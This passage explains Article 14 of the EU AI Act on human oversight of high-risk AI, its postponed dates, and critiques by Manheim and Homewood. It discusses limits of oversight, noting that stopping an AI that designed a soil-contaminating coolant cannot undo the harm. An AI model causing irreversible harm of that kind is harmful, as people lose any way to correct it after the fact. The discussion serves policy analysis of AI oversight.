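*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police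 and border control.

This duty doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Systems on the market before these dates generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

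Article 14 assumes that a competent person with suitable tools can interpret the output. It allows that person to disregard an output but doesn't require them to reject one they can't understand. A stop button helps only if the harm ends when the system stops, and switching off the AI that designed the coolant would not remove the compound from the soil. Article 14 covers only high-risk systems as the Act defines them, so it might not apply to an AI that designs coolants.

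Manheim and Homewood object that the Act treats human oversight as effective without giving evidence. They want developers to show that their form of oversight is good enough for each risk and to explain how it might fail. This would reverse the burden of proof for the whole system instead of for each proposal. They add that in some cases no existing method of supervision is enough.

Developers already release AI work that they haven't fully checked, as OpenAI did with its 722 mathematical manuscripts. Publishing first and correcting later is reasonable in mathematics, because a false theorem usually does little harm before somebody withdraws it. That policy would not have worked for the coolant, which nobody could remove from the soil.
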